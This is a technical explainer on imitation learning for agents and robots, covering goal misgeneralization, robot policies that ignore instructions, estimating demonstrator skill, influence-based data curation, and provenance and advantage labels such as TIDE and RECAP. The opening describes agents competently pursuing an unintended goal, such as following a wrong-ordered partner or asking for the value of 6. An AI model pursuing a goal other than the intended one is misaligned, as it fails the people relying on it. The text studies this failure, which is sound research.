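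When two goals fit the training data equally well, an agent may later pursue the wrong one. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one intended in training. Shah and colleagues exclude cases in which the agent stops functioning. For example, an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a simulated landscape got stuck when they turned its view upside down. It got stuck because it had lost ability, not because its goal had changed.

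The correct order of the spheres varied between episodes. The agent received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could observe its past rewards. During training, a partner program often visited the spheres in the right order, but sometimes disappeared partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it and incurring penalties, although random movement would usually have earned a total of 0 or 1. It still moved skillfully around obstacles. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the paper that introduced the agent, reports that the agent repeated an incorrect path after its partner had gone. The agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. The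 paper suggests adding unreliable partners and partners with other objectives, which would give the agent a reason to learn whom to follow.

This agent was trained by reinforcement learning, not cloning, and it imitated its partner because doing so earned rewards. The rewards were correct, but the agent never learned from them to stop following, because its partner had always known the way. A clone gets no reward, so the recorded actions are its only evidence of which goal was intended. It would learn to abandon a bad partner only if demonstrators had done so in the recordings.

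Shah and colleagues also give an example without reinforcement learning. They showed Gopher, a language model, ten dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then calculates an expression. In all ten dialogues, it was right to ask a question before answering. When they then asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked for the value of 6. Many of the paper's examples were designed to produce such failures, so they do not show how common the problem is.

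The evidence from reinforcement learning has since grown. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from over 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 new environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes the average reward, but not when it minimizes the largest shortfall from the best possible reward in any environment. The cloning loss is also an average, so rare situations that distinguish two goals have little influence on it.

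### Tests with cloned robots

Recent tests show similar failures in vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction and learn mainly from demonstrations. If each scene in the data comes with only one task, the demonstrations fit both "do what the instruction says" and "do what people usually do in this scene".

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters, and when researchers removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the air. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, and the robot carried out the original task in nearly all attempts.

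*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with four newer policies. The table shows which object the robot tried to reach.

| Setting | Policy | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
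| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The robots retained their skill. In simulation, GR00T completed the original task in 90.9% of attempts, although nobody had asked it to. *What Matters, When?* (2026) notes that an ordinary success rate cannot distinguish a policy that does this from one that can no longer grasp objects.

Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of the policies π0.5 and GR00T, and these classifiers identified the object requested in the instruction almost perfectly. A policy can therefore represent what someone asked for without acting on it.

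How much the instruction matters depends on the training data. With a random sentence in place of the instruction, π0.5 still completed the original task 64.9% of the time in scenes that each had their own target object. Its success fell from 98.0% to 11.7% in a set of tasks that share the same objects and layout, where only the instruction shows what to do.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded where the gripper first closed to examine what six policies do instead of reaching for the requested object. When they kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, three policies went to where the scene's original target was. The other three, including π0.5 in most attempts, went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. These three did respond to the instruction, but they treated the object's name as referring to a place.

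Jiang and colleagues recorded which object the robot approached. A robot that goes to where the requested object stood in training will appear to ignore the instruction if the original object is now there. This may explain some of their results.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five policies almost always went to the requested object's old position, as a rat acting from habit would. The exception, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Its internal activity also linked the object's name to the object's new position in the image, so the policy often located the object correctly but sent the arm elsewhere.

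To find out why, the researchers blocked two routes by which the instruction can influence the arm. One passes through the image, where the policy locates the named object, and the other leads directly from the words to the action. In a stricter count that excluded cases a remembered location could explain, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the image route reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

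The policy thus tended both to reach for the named object and to go where that object used to be. In the original scenes, both tendencies led to the same place, and the policy reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts even with the direct route blocked. This resembles causal confusion, since the object's usual place predicted the demonstrators' movements but was not what they were reaching for.

Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the image route's influence and removed the direct route's influence while the robot acted, without retraining the model. On a larger set of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 reached the right object in 52.6% of attempts, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%.

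## Estimating each demonstrator's skill and influence

Ordinary cloning weights demonstrators by how much data they supply in each state. If each recording is labeled with its demonstrator, a program can instead estimate each person's skill and learn mainly from the more skilled people, even if nobody has graded the demonstrations. Beliaev and colleagues compare this to learning chess from games labeled with the players' names but not their ratings.

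### Fitting skill and policy together

Their method, ILEED (imitation learning by estimating expertise of demonstrators), assumes that everyone is trying to follow the same ideal policy π*. Demonstrator i has a skill level between 0 and 1 in each state:

ρᵢ(s) = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ)

Here f(s) is a list of numbers for the skills that the state calls for, and ωᵢ is a list of how good the demonstrator is at each of them. The program multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and the function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Someone who washes dishes well and vacuums badly would get a high level at the sink and a low one on the carpet.

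If there are |A| possible actions, the model of each demonstrator is

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|

In state s, demonstrator i follows the ideal policy with probability ρᵢ(s) and otherwise picks an action at random. For continuous actions, the model centers all demonstrators' actions on the same values and gives less skilled ones a wider spread.

Training fits the ideal policy π* and both sets of skill numbers together by minimizing −E[log πᵢ(a | s)]. This is the usual cloning loss, except that each action is scored under the model of the person who took it. If every skill level is 1, the method reduces to ordinary cloning. After training, the agent uses only π* to act.

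In one of the paper's examples, the ideal policy takes the first of three actions 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. One demonstrator follows this policy exactly, while another takes the three actions 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. With equal amounts of data from each, ordinary cloning takes the first action 60% of the time. ILEED recovers the 80% and gives the second demonstrator a skill level of 1/7, because 1/7 × 80% + 6/7 × 33% = 40%.

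An ideal policy that always took the first action, with skill levels of 70% and 10% for the two demonstrators, would explain the recordings from this state equally well. Beliaev and colleagues prove that data from related states can distinguish the two explanations, provided the skills each state requires are known. An agent that always takes the most likely action would behave the same under either explanation.

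### How much the estimates help

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%. In their rounded results, however, ILEED only ties with ordinary cloning in 8 of those 21 settings.

Some of ILEED's largest gains over cloning came in a simple obstacle-avoidance game with ten simulated demonstrators. When one demonstrator acted correctly 99% of the time and the other nine acted almost entirely at random, cloning earned 0.18 and ILEED earned 0.91. When all ten acted correctly 99% of the time, cloning earned 0.63 and ILEED earned 0.94. Telling good demonstrators from bad ones cannot explain the second gap, since all ten were equally good.

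The human data came from the nut task of Mandlekar and colleagues. Their 2021 comparison had already shown that weaker operators' demonstrations can help a cloned policy with a memory. Those demonstrations hurt IRIS, a method that also uses rewards, and its success rate fell from 60% with the Better pair's recordings to 53% with all six operators' recordings. The table shows the effect of adding ILEED to cloning with a memory.

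| Operators in the data | Cloning with memory | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39% | 47% |
| Okay | 45% | 53% |
| Better | 66% | 73% |
| Worse and Okay | 55% | 59% |
| Worse and Better | 73% | 77% |
| Okay and Better | 74% | 77% |
| All six | 78% | 78% |

ILEED helped most when both operators had the same grade, and not at all with all six operators. If the benefit came from separating skilled from unskilled operators, it should have been largest with all six, the most varied group. Each of ILEED's figures averages only three training runs, though, so the pattern could be partly chance.

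There is better evidence that the skill estimates themselves are meaningful. Beliaev and colleagues divided chess players into five groups by rating and gave the program king-and-pawn endgames from each group. Its estimates put the groups in the correct order but ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

Another experiment tested skill that varies by state. Three simulated demonstrators each mastered one of three consecutive tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. Cloning scored 0.10, the best demonstrator 0.44 and ILEED 0.70. ILEED scored 0.19 when it used a single skill level per demonstrator, and 0.10 when the recordings were not labeled by demonstrator. Only this experiment used a separate skill level for each state, because doing so did not improve performance in the others. When all three demonstrators were competent at all three tasks, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94.

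### When most demonstrators share a mistake

ILEED models mistakes as random, so it cannot represent a demonstrator who reliably does the wrong thing. In its model, even a demonstrator with no skill takes the better of two possible actions half the time. In the cup example, experts straighten a tipped cup 95% of the time, while novices straighten it only 30% of the time and otherwise let go, so no single ideal policy can fit both groups.

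The program has to treat one group as acting at random. Treating the novices this way raises the loss by 0.08 for each recorded novice action, which is the divergence between a 30/70 split and an even one. Treating the experts this way raises it by 0.49 for each recorded expert action. Treating the experts as random therefore gives the lower total loss once novices supply more than about 86% of the data in that state.

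When experts give 90% of the demonstrations, novices still supply 69% of the tipped-cup data. ILEED would learn to straighten the cup 95% of the time, compared with half the time for ordinary cloning. When experts and novices give equal numbers of demonstrations, novices supply 95% of the tipped-cup data. ILEED would then treat letting go as correct and estimate that the experts have no skill with tipped cups. It would straighten the cup 30% of the time, slightly less often than ordinary cloning. Estimating a single skill level for each person might prevent this, because the estimate would also reflect the experts' reliability with upright cups.

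The model can also mistake a different goal for a lack of skill. If one driver always hurries and another always drives carefully, the model can rate only one of them as skilled in states where they act differently. When both are equally consistent, it treats the behavior of the driver with more data in a state as ideal there and rates the other as unskilled.

### Asking a person which group is skilled

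*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allows for systematic mistakes. It assumes that a share αᵢ of demonstrator i's recorded actions comes from an optimal policy and the rest from a worse policy, which need not be random. Both policies are the same for all demonstrators, but αᵢ varies.

The program trains a classifier to predict who produced each recorded action. If one person acts optimally 90% of the time and another 10%, an action that almost certainly came from the first person is probably optimal. A formula combines the classifier's predictions with each person's share of optimal actions to give the probability that each action is optimal. The program starts with random shares, calculates these probabilities, uses them to update the shares, and repeats the last two steps.

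This procedure can separate the two policies but cannot identify the better one, because swapping them and replacing every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ fits the data equally well. The researchers therefore have an expert check how the program classified five recorded actions, and they reverse all the scores if most of the classifications are wrong. Checking only one action worked about as well.

They tested the method on simulated robots with six demonstrators. The good actions came from a fully trained program and the bad ones from a version saved early in its training, much like the machine-generated demonstrations of Mandlekar and colleagues. When the demonstrators' shares of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%, the method estimated them almost exactly. When the shares ranged only from 5% to 15%, it overestimated them, and on one robot more than half of the actions it marked as good were bad. The method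 relies on differences between demonstrators, so it has little information to use when they all err equally often.

The scores then serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, and the program keeps correcting them as it learns. With the wide range of skill, the four-legged robot earned 6,085, compared with 1,428 for ILEED and 1,342 for ordinary cloning. With the low range, it still earned 5,932, although only 10% of the recorded actions were good.

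The comparison with ILEED favors the new method, which lets the agent practice in the environment. Pan, Lu and colleagues attribute ILEED's poor results partly to distribution shift, which practice reduces. But their method also got at least twice as much reward as three other methods that could practice.

Besides deciding who is skilled, the expert's answers may also decide whose goal the agent serves. This would happen if one of the two policies in the data came from hurried drivers and the other from careful drivers.

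### Imitating actions near the demonstrated ones

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, do not estimate anyone's skill. They treat each recorded action as an approximation of what the person meant to do, and let the policy choose anything within a radius Δ of it. Let C be the set of actions within that radius, π(C | s) the total probability the policy gives them, and π̂ the policy restricted to C and rescaled to add up to one. The loss for each recorded action is then

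H(π̂) − log π(C | s)

The first term is small if the policy consistently chooses one action within the radius, and the second is small if the policy stays within the radius. If one operator moves the arm at 10 centimeters per second and another at 12, a radius of 1 lets the policy choose 11 without penalty. With a radius of zero, C contains only the recorded action, and the loss is the same as in ordinary cloning.

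The researchers had 20 people steer a robot arm to play air hockey for two minutes each, and pooled the recordings, including those where players missed the puck. In 50 trials per method, robots trained with the new loss hit the puck significantly more often than those trained with ordinary cloning or ILEED. ILEED barely moved the arm, but it normally needs information about who made each recording, which the researchers had removed.

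A method that favors the most common action sometimes did better when the demonstrators were simulated and usually acted perfectly, as the majority-voting argument implies.

In tests with human data, performance first rose with the radius and then fell, sometimes below that of ordinary cloning. In the example of drivers swerving 30 degrees to either side of a tree, a radius of 30 degrees would bring back the crash that mode averaging causes, because driving straight ahead is within 30 degrees of both swerves. The method also cannot correct a mistake that most demonstrators share, because the simplest policy close to their actions contains the same mistake.

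### Why skill is not a fixed property of a demonstrator

These methods rate people or actions, but a demonstration's usefulness also depends on the policy that learns from it. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi et al., 2026), 18 novices and 4 experts steered a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Some novices saw the hand's real shape, while others saw only points marking its joints and fingertips, with either all the points emphasized or only those on the thumb and index finger.

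The researchers trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. One type of policy received the robot's joint positions and a three-dimensional image of the scene, and another received only the positions of points on the hand and the mug. The table shows how often each policy succeeded within 400 steps.

| Source of the demonstrations | Policy given the scene | Policy given points |
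|---|---|---|
| Experts, real hand | 62% | 70% |
| Novices, real hand | 48% | 56% |
| Novices, all points emphasized | 54% | 54% |
| Novices, thumb and index finger emphasized | 46% | 57% |

The experts' recordings were the most useful for both policies, even though every demonstration in the training sets had succeeded. Among the novices, the group whose recordings were least useful for one policy had the most useful recordings for the other. Each novice group had only six people, and some of the differences are small. Still, a skill score calculated without reference to the policy could not have predicted this reversal.

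### Comparing the agent with separate clones

To find out whom a trained agent follows, one can clone each demonstrator separately and see which clone best predicts the agent's actions. For clones A and B, the evidence in favor of A is

Σₜ [log π_A(aₜ | sₜ) − log π_B(aₜ | sₜ)]

where aₜ is what the agent did in state sₜ. Suppose clone A has an average advantage of 0.1 nats per action, which means that it typically gives the agent's action about 10% more probability than B does. A single action then reveals almost nothing. After 50 independent pieces of evidence the total is 5 nats, and if A and B were equally likely at the start, the odds are e⁵, or 148 to 1, in favor of A.

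Successive actions are often not independent. If the agent makes a choice and then repeats it for five steps, 50 actions contain only ten choices. Scoring those actions with clones that take only the current state as input would count each choice five times. The actual evidence would be about 1 nat, or odds of less than 3 to 1.

A total can also hide the agent's switch from one demonstrator to another. Suppose the expert's clone has an advantage of 0.1 nats on each of 90 actions with an upright cup, and the novice's clone has an advantage of 0.5 nats on each of ten actions with a tipped one. Overall, the odds favor the expert by 55 to 1, but on the tipped-cup actions alone they favor the novice by 148 to 1. Comparing the clones separately for each kind of state is therefore more informative.

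The odds also cover only the demonstrators on the list, and they don't measure how well any clone predicts the agent. One way to check the fit is to test each clone on recordings of its own demonstrator that were held back from training. If A's clone predicts the agent much worse than it predicts A, the agent is not simply imitating A. A clone trained on everyone's data is another candidate to include, since the agent may be following the mixture. States that a demonstrator never visited are best left out, because that person's clone can only guess there.

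Even when the agent's behavior matches a demonstrator's very closely, the agent may have learned it from someone else. If demonstrators A and C both approach the table from the left, the agent may act like A because of C's recordings.

### Influence functions

The direct way to measure what a demonstration contributed is to remove it, retrain the agent and compare. Doing this for every demonstration would take as many training runs as there are demonstrations. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. As *TUCO* (2026), a paper on choosing simulated robot data, explains, they calculate what would happen if one training example counted slightly more:

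influence of z on f = −∇f · M⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here f is whatever the researcher wants to measure, and ∇ℓ(z) shows how the loss on example z changes with the model's parameters. The matrix M contains the second derivatives of the whole training loss, which determine how far the parameters move when an example is given more weight. ∇f converts that movement into a change in f. Removing one of n examples changes f by about −1/n times the influence.

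The cars that steer around a tree provide a simple test of the influence estimate. Suppose there are 100 recordings, and minimizing squared error again gives an angle of 12 degrees left. One 30-degree left swerve has an influence of 30 − 12 = 18 degrees on this angle. Dividing by the 100 recordings, removing that swerve should shift the angle by −0.18 degrees. Retraining on the other 99 recordings shifts it by −0.182 degrees.

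For a robot, the interesting quantity is success rather than prediction error, but success depends on the physical world, which the formula does not contain. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, solve this problem by running the trained policy several times. They first calculate how much each recorded action influenced the probability of each action the robot took. They then add up these influences for a whole demonstration, counting them as positive in attempts that succeeded and negative in attempts that failed:

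influence of a demonstration = E[(R / T) Σ Σ (influence of recorded action on robot's action)]

R is 1 for success and −1 for failure, T is the number of steps, and the sums run over the robot's actions and the demonstration's. A demonstration scores well if training on it made the robot's actions in successful attempts more likely, and badly if it did so for failed attempts. The formula follows from a standard reinforcement learning result that expresses the change in expected return in terms of changes in the probabilities of the actions taken.

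Without the factor R, the same influences show whose recordings made the robot act as it did, whether or not it succeeded. For example, if the robot lets go of a tipped cup, one could add up the influences on that action separately for novices and experts.

Agia and colleagues report that policies trained on less than a third of the data selected by these scores can match the best results on the simulated tasks of Mandlekar and colleagues. They found similar gains on real robots. Every demonstration in their setting had succeeded at its task, so discarding failures would have removed nothing. They also found that choosing demonstrations by some intuitive measures of quality led to worse policies than choosing them at random.

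The scores estimate the effect of a small change in the weight of one demonstration, but selecting data may remove hundreds at once. If two demonstrations are nearly identical, removing either one may hardly matter, although removing both would. Large neural networks also require approximations of M.

*DataMIL* (2025) instead uses datamodels, which predict a policy's performance from the set of examples used to train it. The data it selected produced better policies than data chosen by several existing methods, in simulation and on real robots. But fitting the datamodels takes several times as much computation as training a policy on all the data, and the user still has to decide how much data to keep.

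*Quality over Quantity* (2026) measures influence on the prediction error for held-out demonstrations, and rescales the gradients to make the estimates more stable. *ATHENA* (2026) adapts the approach of Agia and colleagues to a larger robot model, π0. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) avoids a separate training run by passing the candidate demonstrations through a policy already trained on other data.

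To compare such methods fairly, *CuraEval* (2026) proposes a test in which each method keeps 25%, 50% or 75% of 300 demonstrations of mixed skill. The test compares the resulting policy with policies trained for the same number of steps on random subsets of the same size, on subsets chosen by simple rules, and on all the data. The comparison with all the data matters because discarding weaker demonstrations can do harm, as it did in the nut task.

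### Which habits survive cloning

Some of a demonstrator's habits influence the agent more than others. For *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer team trained four policies to move a block with one robot arm and then the other. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. On average, these flawed demonstrations had 33% longer wrist paths than the clean ones and 1.8 times the jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes.

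| | Demonstrations: 0% flawed | Demonstrations: 80% flawed | Policy: 0% flawed | Policy: 80% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path (m) | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| Jerk (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 5.46 | 3.23 | 4.21 |

Between the cleanest and the most flawed training sets, the average path length grew by 0.215 meters in the demonstrations and 0.194 meters in the policies' movements, which gives the 90% mentioned earlier. The policies reproduced only about 45% of the extra jerk.

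The state-weighted mixture may explain the difference. Once the arm has left the direct route on a detour, nearly all the data there come from other detours, so the policy completes the detour. Abrupt movements, by contrast, probably occur at different moments in different recordings, so a policy that learns what people typically do next smooths them out.

With half of the demonstrations flawed, the demonstrations' average path was 0.14 meters longer than in the clean set, and the policy's was 0.12 meters longer. This is close to what average occupancy predicts, so the policies did not simply copy the majority. Brief slowdowns, however, did not rise steadily with the share of flawed demonstrations.

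These policies plan a short sequence of movements at a time. With only 20% flawed data, the mismatch in speed between consecutive sequences rose from 0.36 to 0.58, although overall jerk hardly changed. With 80% flawed data, the robot took 29% longer to finish.

The experiment covered one task and one model, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. But they suggest that a robot's route is better evidence than its smoothness of whose recordings influenced it. If a robot takes a clumsy operator's detours but moves smoothly, that operator's influence could be easy to miss.

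## Training with labels for human and policy actions

Once a robot is in use, its own policy becomes one of the demonstrators. When an operator takes over to fix a problem and then hands back control, the recording is a mixed episode, with actions from both a person and a policy. The person's share can be tiny. When Gu and colleagues had a two-armed robot insert a screwdriver bit into a holder, operators controlled 1,432 of the 38,839 recorded steps, or 3.7%.

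### What cloning a mixed episode teaches

The old policy supplies most of the data in the states where it makes its mistakes, because the operator usually takes over only afterwards. Suppose that at one point in the task the cup robot tilts the cup too far 20% of the time, while people do so 5% of the time. If the policy supplies 90% of the data in that state, a new policy cloned from all the recordings will tilt the cup too far

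0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 18.5%

of the time. Operators supply most of the data on what to do next, so the new policy will be better at straightening the cup. But it will tilt the cup almost as often as before.

Discarding failed episodes doesn't solve this. If the operator rescues the cup, the episode counts as a success and the policy's mistake stays in the training data.

Keeping only the operator's actions removes the mistake. But in the screwdriver task it would also remove 96% of the new data, and most of the rest would come from moments when something had gone wrong.

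### Labeling who acted

Gu and colleagues' system, TIDE (Training in Deployment), keeps both human and policy actions and gives each a provenance label, an extra input that indicates whether a person or a policy produced it. The system starts with a policy trained on human demonstrations of the task. This policy plans 50 actions at a time, or about 1.7 seconds of movement. While the robot works, the system records every action and its source. After each attempt, the operator confirms whether it succeeded, and the system discards the failed attempts.

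The system then divides the recordings into chunks of 50 consecutive actions. It labels a chunk "human" if the person chose all 50 actions and "policy" if the policy chose all 50. It does not train on chunks with actions from both sources.

This rule discards a lot of data around each takeover. If a chunk can start at any step, a takeover of 100 steps in the middle of an attempt yields 51 human chunks and 98 mixed ones. A takeover of fewer than 50 steps yields no human chunks, so the operators' 1,432 steps in the screwdriver task could include at most 28 takeovers long enough to use. No training example starts in the last 49 steps before a takeover, when the mistake is often under way, though actions from those steps can still appear at the end of earlier chunks.

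Five out of six training examples come from the robot's time in use, and the rest come from the original demonstrations, which are all labeled "human". The system balances human and policy chunks among the new examples. Without this balancing, the operators' corrections would have little influence, since the policy took 26 times as many steps as the operators in the screwdriver task. The learner releases an updated policy after every five successful attempts. Whenever the policy acts, the system sets the policy's label to "human".

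In the ideal case, setting the label changes the cloned policy to

π(a | s, human) = π(a | s) × P(human | s, a) / P(human | s)

Here P(human | s) is the share of the data in state s that came from people, and P(human | s, a) is their share of the recordings of action a in that state. Suppose the old policy supplies 90% of the data for a tipped cup and straightens it 30% of the time, while operators supply the other 10% and straighten it 95% of the time. Without labels, the new policy straightens the cup 36.5% of the time. People supplied 26% of the recordings in which the cup was straightened, which is 2.6 times their 10% share of all the data for that state. Conditioning on the human label therefore multiplies the 36.5% by 2.6, raising it to 95%.

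That is the operators' own rate. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training with labels gives the same result as training on human actions alone. Any benefit from including the policy's actions must therefore come from what the network learns across both labels when data are limited. For example, TIDE's network also learns to predict the next video frames, and it may learn as much about how objects move from the policy's actions as from a person's.

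The label describes only the chunk the network is predicting, so it would not prevent self-delusion in an agent that remembers its own earlier actions.

### TIDE's results

Gu and colleagues tested TIDE on four tasks: inserting the screwdriver bit, folding a towel, hanging a towel, and packing a chain into a box. Each policy made 20 attempts at each task without help, and the researchers counted the milestones it reached. TIDE made more progress on all four tasks than the policy it started from. It also beat a policy that received a matching amount of new human demonstrations instead. However, both comparisons change the data as well as the labels.

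In a third comparison, the robot kept its original policy while the system collected data, and the policy was trained afterwards with the same kind of labels as TIDE. TIDE made equal progress on two tasks and more on the other two, but it never completed more than two extra attempts out of 20. This comparison tests the value of updating the policy during use, but not the effect of the labels.

Only one experiment isolates the effect of the labels, and it covers only the screwdriver task. The task has two milestones, picking up the bit and inserting it, so 20 attempts give 40 milestones. TIDE reached 32 (80%), compared with 26 (65%) without labels and 27 (67.5%) with human chunks alone. The policy's actions thus seem to have helped only when the network could tell them apart from the operators'. But a difference of five or six milestones could be partly chance, and Gu and colleagues did not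 measure how much results vary when the whole procedure is repeated.

### Whole episodes or only the corrections

*Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared training on whole episodes with training on corrections alone, without using labels. The tasks were folding a box and hanging up a jacket with a mobile two-armed robot. The first policy, trained on people doing the tasks with handheld grippers, made 6.8% of the possible progress. Operators then corrected the robot in two rounds, each supplying 60 successful episodes per task. Adding the whole episodes to the training data raised average progress to 79.8%, while adding only the operators' actions raised it to 69.8%.

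In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite with a real robot arm. Performance fell when they included the parts of episodes in which the policy had acted alone, so they trained only on the corrections and the original demonstrations. In simulation they kept the policy's actions, which they suspect were of higher quality there.

The starting data may also explain part of the difference. Handheld grippers record how a person moved but not which commands would make a robot move that way, so Liu and colleagues had to estimate the commands. The starting data therefore lacked real commands, and even the policy's own actions supplied some that had led to success. Smith and colleagues' policy had learned from people who steered the robot itself, so its data already contained real commands.

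One compromise is to keep the policy's actions but train on them less often. Ouyang, Lai and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated assembly task in *Visuo-tactile Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation with Auxiliary Tactile Dynamics Prediction*. A program with full access to the simulator took over whenever the robot went clearly wrong, and they kept only the successful episodes from this mixed control. About 50% of their training examples came from the program's corrections, 33% from expert demonstrations and 17% from the robot's own actions. They did not test other proportions.

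### Blending the two sources

Smith and colleagues' main proposal is to combine the person's action with the policy's during a takeover:

executed action = α × policy's action + (1 − α) × person's action

The number α falls when the two actions point in different directions, when the policy is in an unfamiliar state, or when the person pushes the controls hard. This limits the danger of averaging the two actions. If the person steers left around an obstacle and the policy steers right, α drops to nearly zero and the person takes full control. During takeovers by experienced operators, α averaged 0.50, so neither "human" nor "policy" would be an accurate label for the recorded actions.

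After five rounds of corrections, the policy trained on blended actions scooped almonds into a bag in 50% of attempts, compared with 15% for a policy trained on ordinary takeovers. For putting a can in a cupboard, the success rates were 70% and 40%. Each rate comes from 20 attempts. Two of the researchers supplied these corrections. When 14 people with little robot experience supplied them instead, both methods improved the policies less.

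Blended actions appear to be useful training data in themselves. In a simulated coffee-making task, a policy trained only on the person's part of each executed blended action succeeded 23% of the time after three rounds, compared with 27% for a policy trained on the full blended actions. The gap was larger in the first two rounds. Blending also made changes of control 57% smoother and kept corrections closer to movements already in the training data.

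### Labeling how good an action was

A provenance label records whether a human or the policy took an action, but not how good the action was. If a novice takes over and lets go of the cup too early, that action gets the same label as an expert carefully setting it down. Anything the policy does better than its operators is labeled "policy", which the system avoids when the robot acts. If two operators want different things, the policy still learns a mixture of both under the "human" label.

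RECAP, a method that the robotics company Physical Intelligence first released in 2025, instead labels actions by their estimated benefit. It first trains a value function, a network that predicts from the current state how well the rest of an attempt will go (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026, *π*0.6*). Each step of an attempt subtracts 1 point, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. The value V(s) of a state is therefore minus the expected number of remaining steps, and lower still if failure is likely.

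The advantage of a sequence of N actions is the difference between the expected result after taking them and the result expected before:

A = E[rewards over the next N steps + V(state after N steps)] − V(current state)

Suppose the value function predicts that a task will take 200 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 130 more. The estimated advantage is −50 − 130 + 200 = 20, so these actions saved about 20 steps. If the robot had fumbled the cup and the second prediction had been 190, the advantage would have been −40.

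During training, the policy receives the words "Advantage: positive" as an extra input if the advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Operators' corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. The policy learns from all the data, including failed attempts. When the robot works on its own, the label is always positive and the value function is not used.

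The formula for the "human" label also applies when "positive" replaces "human". The policy starts from the mixture of people and earlier policies in the data and moves towards actions that did better than this mixture usually does in the same state. These actions may come mostly from an expert in one state and mostly from an earlier policy in another.

Amin and colleagues found that RECAP more than doubled successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In another test, they laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

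The researchers also compared ways of using the same data on a simpler laundry task. Giving more weight to actions with a high advantage, instead of labeling them, produced policies with a reasonable success rate, but they were much slower. RECAP did worse on this task when trained without the robot's own attempts, although the researchers found that the relative value of corrections and autonomous data depends on the task.

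Several later systems adopted the method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it to a humanoid robot for shops. *SOP* (2026) applies it to many tasks at once and updates the policy while the robots work, but leaves the value function unchanged. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, uses a version of RECAP as a baseline, giving the positive label only to the 30% of moments with the highest estimated advantage.

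### When a good outcome was luck

It might seem simpler to label each action with the result that followed and then ask the policy for a good result. But a good result may be due to luck. Suppose demonstrators choose equally often between a gamble, which pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and a safe action that always pays 5. The gamble is worth only 1 on average. If the label is the payoff R, the cloned policy is

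π(a | s, R) ∝ π(a | s) × P(R | s, a)

Only the gamble can yield 10, so a policy asked for 10 always gambles. It imitates the demonstrators who gambled and won, but its own gambles can still lose. Asking for 5 would make it choose the safe action, but the user would have to know in advance that 5 is the best payoff an action can reliably produce.

Labels that record only success or failure are less misleading. If the gamble succeeds 10% of the time and the safe action always does, training on the successes alone reduces the share of gambles from 50% to 9%.

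The advantage avoids the problem because it compares averages. The average payoff in this state is 3. The gamble's advantage is 1 − 3 = −2 and the safe action's is 5 − 3 = 2, so only the safe action gets the positive label.

This works only if the estimate is an average. If a program calculates the advantage from a single recorded payoff, a winning gamble has an advantage of 10 − 3 = 7 and also gets the positive label.

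| Training method | Share of gambles | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 50% | 3 |
| Asking for a payoff of 10 | 100% | 1 |
| Positive advantage, one recorded payoff | 9% | 4.6 |
| Positive advantage, average payoff | 0% | 5 |

A high threshold can bring the problem back. In the version that uses one recorded payoff, every positive example would be a lucky gamble if only advantages above 5 counted as positive.

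RECAP's estimate falls between the two versions. It uses what happened over the next N steps of one recording, then the value function's prediction for everything after that. Because the prediction averages over many attempts, luck after the N steps tends to cancel out, but luck within them still affects the estimate.

A reliable average requires many attempts in similar states, a record of how each one ended, and a value function whose inputs include what affects the result. The data must also include failures, because a gamble whose losses were never recorded would appear to yield 10 every time. TIDE discards its failures, so its data could not support such estimates, but TIDE does not need the estimates. In RECAP, people still have to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

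### Credit for a rescue

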